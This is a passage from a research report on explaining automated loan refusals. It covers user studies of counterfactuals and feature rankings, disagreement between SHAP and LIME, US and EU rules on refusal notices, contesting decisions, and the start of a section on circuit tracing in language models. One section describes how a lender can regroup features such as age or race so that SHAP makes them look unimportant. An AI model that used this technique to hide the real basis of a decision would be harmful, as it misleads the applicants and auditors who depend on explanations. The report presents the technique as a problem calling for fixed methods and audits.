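Glass-Box offered only counterfactuals, but Sokol and Flach planned a later system that would add feature importance, rules and similar cases, and let people move between them. A hidden researcher would stand in for the speech software so that the software's faults would not affect the results. They would test whether people gave less weight to counterfactuals that used unimportant features. They also asked what would happen to people's confidence if most counterfactuals used features that another explanation had marked as unimportant.

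Their paper proposes the test but does not run it. A fair version would have to give participants a purpose, because discounting low-ranked features helps with some purposes and hurts with others. It would help the applicant look for an error in her file, since late payments affect her score the most, but it would hurt her if she were looking for something to change. Time in the job is the only feature she could safely ignore for both purposes.

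A drop in confidence also needs careful interpretation. If the applicant sees the counterfactual about income and savings next to a chart with late payments at the top, she might conclude that one explanation is wrong, although both are valid. Her loss of confidence would then come from a misunderstanding, but it could be sensible if the system's explanations were unreliable.

### One counterfactual or twenty-three

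In *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) tested whether people understand a loan refusal better when they see many counterfactuals instead of one. The 109 participants, who knew little about AI or finance, read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer seeking a loan to furnish a flat. A model trained on the German credit data judged Swann unlikely to repay. One group saw a single counterfactual, and another saw 23, each changing at most two features. A third group saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them. The tools included a label on each counterfactual showing how feasible the change was, and filters to show the most varied examples or one type of change.

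All three groups answered seven questions about the kind of explanation they had seen and about one counterfactual that every group saw. People who saw only that counterfactual answered 4.16 correctly on average, compared with 5.14 for those who saw 23 and 5.0 for those who also had the tools, and both improvements were statistically significant. The extra examples helped people understand even a single counterfactual, perhaps by making it clearer what a counterfactual explanation is.

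The comparison tools did not improve understanding further. On a longer set of 14 questions, people with 23 examples scored 9.78 without the tools and 9.66 with them. The group with the tools was the most satisfied, and the only one significantly more satisfied than the people with one example. A lender would therefore rate the tools more highly if it measured customers' satisfaction than if it tested their understanding.

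Bove also came closer to measuring choice by asking participants in an open question which examples they would select to explain the refusal. Of about 36 people in each group, ten with the tools and four without them picked out the most feasible examples. The cards carried feasibility labels set by a finance expert, so some of the ten may have just read the labels. Those labels would not help an applicant whose circumstances differ from what the expert had in mind.

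Fifteen people, eight without the tools and seven with them, thought they could combine changes from separate examples. One suggested a smaller loan, a new job and a ten-year wait, each from a different counterfactual. Such a mixture at best makes a person do more than she needs to, and at worst fails to change the decision. If the lender in the loan example had a pass mark of 75, the applicant could pass by fixing either late payments and income or late payments and savings. Combining income from the first option with savings from the second would give her only 65 points.

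In the group shown a single example, 21 people added reasons of their own, such as the lack of a savings account or a steady job. Fifteen did so in the group with 23 examples, and 11 in the group that also had the tools. People may guess less when they see more examples. But 17 people in each group with 23 examples found the explanations complex, compared with 9 in the group with one. One participant asked for the weight of each feature, which the interface did not show.

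### What makes people pick one change over another

Most programs assume that the best counterfactual is the one closest to the person's actual record. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared this assumption with people's choices. Their distance adds up the changes, each divided by the range of the feature and multiplied by a weight for difficulty:

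weighted distance = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current value of feature i, x′ᵢ is its value in the counterfactual, and wᵢ is its weight. In the loan example, each repair counts as a change of 1, so with equal weights, clearing up the late payments is the closest option. If the applicant instead gives late payments a weight of 5, income 2 and savings 1, clearing up the late payments has a distance of 5. Improving both income and savings has a distance of 3, so it becomes the closer option.

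The researchers first set the weights themselves. In a pilot study, 20 online workers saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals. One was closer to the application by the researchers' weights, and the other was closer without weights. The workers picked the weighted one only 36 percent of the time. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the researchers, and with one another, about which things were hard to change. One worker found education the hardest, while another put it in the middle and named credit score as the hardest.

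The main study estimated personal weights for 41 people, reflecting how difficult each person found each kind of change. A statistical model derived the weights from an hour-long interview in which the person chose between two counterfactuals for each of 25 refused applications. In a second interview, participants saw 15 new pairs, in which one option was closer by their personal weights and the other was closer without weights. They chose the option favored by their personal weights 80.2 percent of the time.

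Choudhury and colleagues also suspected that people prefer round numbers, for example that an applicant would rather raise a monthly income of $5,000 to $5,500 than to $5,257.29. In ten test scenarios, participants chose the rounded values 50.6 percent of the time. Their reasons for doing so concerned effort or long-term benefits, not the rounding, and one participant wanted better numbers rather than nicer-looking ones.

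Participants also had limits on how large a change they would accept. The interviewers increased the preferred change step by step until the participant rejected it or switched to the alternative. One participant refused any option that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of punctual payments. Another could not see their income rising by more than 20 percent without a new job.

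The researchers combined the two findings in a simple model of choice, in which a person first discards every option that exceeds any of her limits, then chooses the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. The model predicted 27 (84 percent) of the 32 choices in which both options were within the person's limits. The researchers built it from the same interviews and acknowledge that it may do worse on new data.

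The model does not use feature importance. It shows that people can choose consistently among counterfactuals without knowing which features counted most in the decision, as long as every option would get them the loan. Its weights describe how hard each change seems to the person, which the lender's software cannot calculate from its own scoring.

Participants may have chosen consistently without choosing well, because nobody in the study had to carry out the change they picked, and it is easy to underestimate how hard a change would be when it is only on paper. One person in the pilot preferred moving from the private sector to a government job over borrowing less. Many of the 41 participants probably came from a university, since the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists. People with more experience of debt may judge differently.

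### Which format people prefer

The applicant might want to choose between a counterfactual and a ranking of features before choosing among counterfactuals. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, measured such preferences with conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people repeatedly choose between two products that differ in several ways at once. A statistical model is then used to estimate how much each property contributed to the choices.

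The products here were explanations of an online advertisement or a loan decision. Each was a counterfactual, a ranking of the features that supported the decision, or a ranking that also included features that counted against it. The explanations listed three or six features, in either specific terms (a particular website) or general ones ("sports websites"). The first study had 216 participants and covered advertisements and refused loans. The second had 960 and covered laptop loans and mortgages, both granted and refused.

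The table shows how much each format raised or lowered an explanation's appeal. The three values in each row add up to roughly zero.

| Decision | Counterfactual | Supporting features | Supporting and opposing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement shown | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 |
| Loan refused (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Laptop loan granted | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage granted | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

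After an approval, people clearly preferred rankings, understandably, since a counterfactual then describes how the borrower could have failed to get the loan. After a refusal, neither study found a significant difference between the formats. Counterfactuals are therefore less popular with the people who would receive them than with researchers, but refused applicants have no clear reason to object to them.

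Participants also preferred six features to three, except after the refusal of a small loan, where the difference was not significant. For loans they preferred specific features, and people who did better on a short test of careful thinking had a stronger preference for them. The preference for longer explanations is a reason to doubt that participants chose well, since six features in a counterfactual could mean six things to change, which few applicants would want. The analysis estimated one effect of length for all formats, so it cannot show whether people judged length differently for counterfactuals.

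Ramon and colleagues asked participants which explanation the person in each story would prefer, and acknowledge that people may choose differently for themselves. They did not test what participants learned from the explanations. The results can help a lender decide which format to show first, but they don't establish which format would help the applicant.

### When two methods disagree

An applicant who compares two counterfactuals can at least judge which change is easier. Data scientists face a harder choice when two attribution methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

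Participants saw a disagreement when two explanations differed in their top features, the order of those features or their signs, or when they ranked two features of interest in a different order. A difference in scores alone did not count, and all but one participant said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations fully agree.

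Two attributions for the loan refusal illustrate the measures. Compared with someone with a spotless record, the applicant loses 30 points for late payments, 20 for income, 15 for savings and 5 for time in the job. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 12, 20, 10 and 0 for the same features. The first four measures below use the top two features, and the last two use all four.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
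|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same sign and rank | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

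The two attributions have the same top two features, late payments and income, but in opposite order. On these features, they agree fully by a measure that ignores order and not at all by one that compares ranks. Over all four features they mostly agree, since only that pair is ordered differently. Each attribution is correct for its own reference, so low agreement doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, and the measures can't show which one to use.

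Krishna and colleagues applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, using data on defendants and borrowers, news articles, and photographs. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features. For a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into meaningful segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored every pixel of the photographs had a correlation of 0.001.

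A separate survey looked at how people choose. Its 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts a defendant's risk score. The researchers told them to assume that the prediction, a high risk of reoffending, was correct. In 68 percent of cases, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on or answer that it depended.

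When SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it about two thirds of the time. They chose one of the gradient methods only 7 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data.

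Nineteen participants also answered questions about disagreements between explanations in their own work, and 14 of them had encountered some. Seven of the 14 used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement. The other two would use another measure, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the 86 percent of responses that the paper reports as relying on arbitrary rules or having no solution.

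The group is too small to show how common the problem is, but the reasons are informative. Always using a favourite method can be reasonable if, for example, someone knows what SHAP measures and wants to know exactly that. Choosing by intuition is riskier. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal. In the first, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second it counted against it. They would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. If the model really had the effect of bankruptcy backwards, the second explanation would be the one to keep, even though it looked wrong.

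### Conflicting explanations in a decision

Disagreement might still be useful if it made people think harder. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* with 213 people who judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. The language model GPT-4o wrote two kinds of explanation. Content explanations discussed the wording of a claim, and social explanations discussed who had made it and in what setting. Different groups saw no explanation, one kind, or both kinds, which either supported the same verdict or contradicted each other. Nobody saw a final verdict from the AI, so people with conflicting explanations had to choose between them.

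| Explanation | Correct judgements | Usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | not asked |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People who saw conflicting explanations did no better than people who saw none, and significantly worse than people who saw only one kind. Yet they rated their explanations as significantly more useful than the people who saw one kind rated theirs. A designer who relied on these ratings would therefore have chosen the less effective system.

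Since the two explanations supported opposite verdicts, one of them always supported the correct one. A person who could tell the better explanation from the worse one would have scored far above 50 percent. In the second study, 158 of the 231 participants saw the explanations one after the other, for claims about COVID-19 or politics. When the explanations conflicted, these participants were right only 22 to 35 percent of the time, so they usually sided with the wrong explanation. The groups without explanations scored 48 percent on COVID-19 and 56 percent on politics, though Gong and colleagues did not include those groups in the statistical tests.

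One possible reason is that people pick whichever explanation supports their first opinion. The researchers checked this in the first study, where participants judged each claim before seeing any explanation. If conflict made it easier to hold on to an opinion, people who saw conflicting explanations should have changed their answers less often and become more confident. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, because people in every group tended to keep their first answer.

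The written comments from the second study are more mixed. Some participants said an explanation had strengthened what they already thought. Others found gaps in the reasoning and became less sure, or looked for evidence that neither explanation gave. A few could not decide. Conflicting explanations do make some people think critically, but in these studies this did not make their answers more accurate.

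People can also avoid choosing among explanations by not reading them. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student dropouts, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 percent of cases. Most also missed an instruction hidden in one explanation, though the researchers concluded that it was too well hidden to test attention fairly. Participants took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one.

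The quick readers still took care with the task itself. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading lowered accuracy. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent afterwards.

But the participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. They were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first answer. Asking people to form an opinion before they see an explanation may therefore make them resist good advice as well as bad.

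### Whether to leave the choice to the user

Sokol and Flach argue that a program does not need a detailed picture of each user in advance if it lets people shape their explanations. The results on difficulty support this argument, because the researchers could not guess what participants would find hard but could learn it from them in an hour.

Choice also takes effort. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, people who gave input on film reviews found the work more mentally demanding, and their judgements did not improve significantly. An applicant who has just been denied a loan may not want to sort through 23 cards. And because many people read for only a few seconds, whoever decides the order of the options still has much of the influence. If a program puts the shortest counterfactual first, this applicant will see her late payments first and may never reach income and savings.

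Explanations also create a risk for the lender. Sokol and Flach point out that each answer from Glass-Box reveals part of the model. If a user learns that she would have got a loan had she been older than 25, she knows that the decision tree splits applicants at that age. With enough questions, someone could reconstruct the tree or learn how to cheat it. The lender could limit the number of questions or say "slightly older" instead of giving the age, but a vague answer is less useful to an honest applicant.

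The case for letting users choose is strongest when the choice depends on something they know. The applicant knows whether she can save more, so the lender should ask her. She can't know whether LIME or SHAP suits the lender's model, or which reference group to use, and the data scientists in the survey often had no good way to decide such things either. The lender should make these decisions itself and tell her what it chose.

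Even a sensible question, such as what a loan applicant can change, can keep her from noticing an error in her file. If she rules out late payments, the program will offer her only explanations based on income and savings, and she will have no reason to check the entry for late payments, which might be wrong. The lender should therefore ask her to check her file before asking what she can change.

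## Reasons given for credit refusals, and explainers with something to gain

Lenders are not entirely free to choose what they tell the people they refuse. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges a lender to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The details are in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator:

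- The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with credit.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

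Telling her only that her score was too low is not enough, according to the regulation as quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bankers.

The notice to the applicant in the loan example could therefore be just "late payments, income, savings". She would know which entries in her file to check, but not whether improving one would be enough or how much it would have to improve.

### From scores to a short list

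The commentary describes two acceptable methods for picking the principal reasons but requires neither. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

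These two methods can produce different lists for the same refusal. The figures for all applicants come from the earlier comparison with the average applicant. The applicants who narrowly passed scored 65. All have late payments and are new in their jobs, but none has a low income or low savings.

| Comparison group | Late payments | Income | Savings | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 12 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
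| Applicants who narrowly passed | 0 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

If the lender compares her with all applicants, the notice lists income, late payments and savings. It lists only income and savings if the lender compares her with those who narrowly passed, even though the late payments lost her the most points and she would have got the loan without them. If the late payments are actually another customer's, she gets no hint that she should check. The ban on leaving out a principal reason may not protect her, since the commentary accepts this same method for deciding which reasons are principal.

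For more complex models, lenders commonly compute SHAP or LIME scores, take the top few features and automatically convert them into standard phrases, as Cheon and colleagues describe. On a scorecard, SHAP reproduces either row of the table, depending on the reference. In a model where features interact, a factor has no points of its own to average, so it is harder to show that SHAP's results are substantially similar to those of the accepted methods.

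### The current state of US rules

On 12 May 2025, the regulator, the CFPB, withdrew two circulars about these notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and a later circular covered the sample forms that lenders use. The official commentary is not on the list, and lenders must still give reasons because the Act and its regulation require it. The NCLC (National Consumer Law Center) notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and that it did not question their content.

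The CFPB has since changed the regulation itself, mainly its rules on discrimination rather than refusal notices, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A lender using a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group now breaks the regulation only if the criterion stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with that intention. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*. An applicant who learns from an explanation that such a criterion counted against her therefore has less to gain from a complaint under this regulation.

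Some states go further. A Colorado law lets people ask for the personal data behind an automated refusal, have errors corrected and request a human review where commercially reasonable, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

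### Explanation rights in the European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes an intense academic debate about whether that right exists.

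The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this debate in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court relied on a different part of the GDPR, the right of access in Article 15, and held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

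The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the loan applicant that she would have got the loan without the late payments, or with a higher income and more savings. Either explanation seems to fit the ruling, so the lender can choose which to give.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the first of them until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, an applicant probably can't rely on it before that date.

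### Reasons that lead nowhere

US notices have several purposes. They should help people discover discrimination, correct errors and get credit in the future. Cheon and colleagues tested whether lists of important features serve the last of these. The formula for their responsiveness score, the chance of getting the loan by changing only one feature, is:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

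Here x is the person's record, f is the model's decision, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes she could make by acting on feature j. Each change includes its side effects, so a change that lengthens her account history also raises her age. If every possible change is equally likely, the score is the share of changes that get her the loan.

In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of these three changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

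The researchers trained three kinds of model on three public credit datasets: HELOC (home-equity credit, 5,842 people), German Credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). For everyone a model refused, they took the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. They ruled out only impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

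The table covers two of the models, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The first three columns of figures divide the refused applicants by what they would have to change.

| Dataset and model | No change works | One feature is enough | Several features needed | SHAP lists without a feature that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
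| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

LIME's lists failed in 42 to 100 percent of cases. Removing features that nobody can change helped, but at least 30 percent of the lists still contained no feature that was enough.

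Some of these failures would have occurred with any method. With logistic regression on HELOC, 59 percent of refused applicants had no single feature they could have changed to get approved. Among the other 41 percent, SHAP listed at least one such feature for slightly more than half. With logistic regression on German Credit, SHAP listed no such feature for any refused applicant, although three quarters of them had one. Only 9 of that dataset's 36 features can change.

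The last column also counts some useful lists as failures. For example, it counts a list that names income and savings as a failure if improving both would get the applicant the loan but improving only one would not.

The applicant in the loan example is in this position if the late payments are really hers. She cannot undo them, so their responsiveness score is 0. No other single improvement would bring her to the pass mark of 60, so the other features also score 0, even though a higher income and more savings together would be enough.

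Cheon and colleagues point out that a row of zeros can mean either that no change to the features would alter the decision or that only changing several together would. In the first case, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. In the second, the lender could warn the applicant not to treat the features as independent. That warning is correct, but it doesn't identify which features she would need to change together, as a counterfactual would.

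They also propose using their scores instead of SHAP and LIME to meet legal requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the US commentary, which requires a lender to state its principal reasons even when the applicant can do nothing about them. A list based on responsiveness would never mention late payments, but an applicant needs to see them listed if the record is wrong. The scores work better as an addition to the principal reasons than as a substitute.

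Even a responsive feature can mislead someone who doesn't know how to change it. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact amounts, one applicant who earned $4,100 a month could have got the loan by changing only her income, but she would have had to earn at least $581 less. Another, who was using 99 percent of his available credit, would have got the loan if he had reduced this to 66 percent, but not if he had reduced it to 55 percent. Fewer than 7 percent of SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that could get the applicant the loan by itself, worked consistently past some threshold and had to change in the direction people would expect.

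The score also depends on the range of changes the calculation allows. If income can rise to a billion dollars, almost every possible change is an enormous raise, and income can score close to 1 even for someone with no prospect of earning enough. The researchers describe their scores as upper limits for reasons like this, and suggest a version that accounts for how hard each change is.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

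A lender may prefer one valid explanation over another because it wants to avoid disputes about its files, keep its model secret or draw attention away from a feature such as age. Barocas and colleagues warned that explanations that highlight a few features give decision-makers unchecked power over what people learn. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) went further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argued that when the law requires an explanation, the people giving and receiving it usually have opposing interests, and that a complex model has too many defensible explanations for anyone to show that the company chose the wrong one.

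In the loan refusal, a lender that expects complaints about its payment records can keep late payments out of the notice just by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed. The lender hasn't said anything false, and the regulator accepts its method.

A lender can also change an explanation by changing how it represents a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of Ann, a 30-year-old who has been wrongly refused a loan. SHAP shows her age as important because few people in the lender's data are that young. Worried about a lawsuit, the lender keeps the model but replaces exact ages with "under 50" and "50 and above" when it computes the explanation. Ann is now in the same age group as most other applicants, so her age appears much less important.

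Hwang and colleagues reproduced this effect with US census data and an XGBoost model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37, although the model and its prediction had not changed.

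They also wrote a program that searches for the age ranges that push age furthest down the ranking. To keep the explanations plausible, the program had to keep fidelity at least as high as with ranges of equal width. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the SHAP values still add up to the model's actual prediction. The program usually made age look less important than equal ranges did. In a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, merging Black and White people into one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero, with fidelity still at 98 percent.

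In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the model on the grouped ages, and the rank of age shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. This is weaker evidence of manipulation because the new model may use age differently. The experiments with a fixed model rule that out, but they used census data and only one kind of model. They also don't show that any lender has manipulated explanations this way.

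A lender could do something similar with a scorecard by splitting late payments into two features, one for credit cards and one for household bills, and deducting 15 points for each. The applicant has both, so her score would still be 30, but low income would now top the list with 20 points. Adding the two deductions back together would reveal the change. Hwang and colleagues do this for race when a model stores it as several yes-or-no features.

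### Fixed methods, alternatives and audits

The simplest remedy is for a regulator to fix the method, the reference and the representation of each feature before any decisions are made, so that the lender can't try several explanations and keep the one it likes. The US commentary only partly does this, since it accepts two reference groups and anything similar. A fixed method would also stop the lender from using random variation between reruns to pick a favourable run. But any single method will leave out something that some applicants need, and the lender still decides how to define its features when it builds the model.

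Lenders could instead disclose the alternatives. In the loan example, the notice could easily give the deductions, name the comparison group and list both ways to get the loan. With a complex model, the full list might run to thousands of explanations, and someone would again have to choose among them. Lenders may also object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. The GDPR protects these to some extent, but under the official guidelines that State and colleagues cite, a company can't use this protection to withhold all information.

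Audits could catch choices that applicants never see, if the auditor has the right data. In the scenario Hwang and colleagues studied, the auditor receives data the company has already processed and can run the model but not inspect it. The auditor might notice that some explanations don't add up to the model's prediction. This happened for about one person in nine in the income data with only two age ranges, and for at most one in fifty with the merged race categories. The researchers offer no technical defence and recommend that audits also cover how companies prepare their data. An auditor with the original records could recompute the explanation using exact ages and see the difference.

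Prescribing the explanation method and auditing its use would complement each other, because a rule about how data is represented has little effect if nobody sees the original data. The applicant would not learn from either measure whether the refusal itself was wrong.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations, even honest ones, can't establish whether a refusal was wrong. They distinguish two kinds of wrong refusal. In one, the applicant would have repaid the loan, which nobody can observe when the lender decides. In the other, her true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, is above the lender's own threshold.

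People usually look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with their expectations. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would approve someone almost identical to an applicant it refused. If the two deserve the same treatment, one decision is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. The model is then probably wrong about something near her case, but correcting it might not change her refusal. Similarly, a rule that conflicts with common sense doesn't establish that her refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such conflicts reveal an error somewhere among similar cases, and they give counterexamples in which the decision being explained is correct.

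They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.
- **Incorrect data.** If the late payments belong to someone else, her correct score is 60, and the lender's own rule requires it to approve her.
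- **Relevant facts that the model ignores.** She might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

Incorrect data is the strongest ground for contesting a refusal, because the lender can reject it only by questioning its own model. Disagreement between models is a weaker ground than the researchers suggest. It is a good reason to review the case, but a lender could reply that most of the models support the refusal. Facts outside the model can be persuasive, but the lender has no formula for weighing them, so the outcome depends on negotiation.

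The argument allows explanations more uses than the paper's title implies. The explanation "without the late payments you would have got the loan" doesn't prove that the record of late payments is wrong. But once the applicant has proof of the error, the explanation shows that it changed the outcome. Without the explanation, she would need what the researchers call what-if access, the ability to test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. The researchers also set aside moral objections to a lender's criteria. In Huang and Grote's hiring example, a counterfactual about race was itself grounds for complaint, whether or not the prediction was accurate.

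Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, since it lets them contest a decision and express their point of view. They admit that training extra models, opening up the system and answering every submission would be costly, but reply that a company should perhaps not automate its decisions if it can't support people who want to contest them.

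Legal experts were also doubtful about standard explanations. State and colleagues contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts acted as a bank's legal adviser and read explanations of two refusals, only one of which involved a customer who really was high-risk. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from DiCE, and LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for the opposite result.

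Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and their answers were nearly the same for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. They preferred local explanations to the global chart, which they considered useless for contesting a decision. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer contest a decision, but the experts were evenly divided on the local SHAP charts. Neither seemed adequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought DiCE's advice would "make a customer happy" but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

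With so few participants, the counts mean little, and State and colleagues don't claim that they apply to lawyers in general. The experts also disagreed about whether the bank and its customer had conflicting interests. The questionnaires showed no concern about this, but in the interviews one participant saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The study did not test what would happen if the bank acted on such conflicts, because the researchers assumed that it gave its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them.

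## Importance and selection in explanations of language models

The same two questions, about importance and choice, arise with language models on a much larger scale. Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model, which writes "approved" or "refused". The input is several pages of text instead of four features, and the computation passes through millions of internal units. The lender could score the words in the file, as LIME does for text, trace the steps inside the model, or prompt the model to explain its answer and pass that explanation on.

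### Tracing one word through a model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In each of the model's layers, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP processes the information at each position. The MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

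Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features, but this report calls them internal features to distinguish them from inputs such as income. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

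The transcoder only approximates the MLPs it replaces. When the researchers replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the added errors make up for whatever the transcoder misses, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The match therefore doesn't show that both models take the same steps.

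An attribution graph is a map of this corrected copy at work on one prompt. Its nodes are:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the internal features active at each position
- the transcoder's errors
- the most likely next tokens.

An edge from one node to another stands for a direct effect. The size of an edge from an internal feature is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. The edges into an internal feature add up to its total input, much as SHAP values add up to a prediction.

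In one example, Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths to the output "DAG", one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through internal features that promote the word's first letter in the right position.

Most effects pass through several nodes, so the importance of a node depends on all the paths from it to the output. The researchers calculate it as follows:

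1. Replace every edge by its absolute value.
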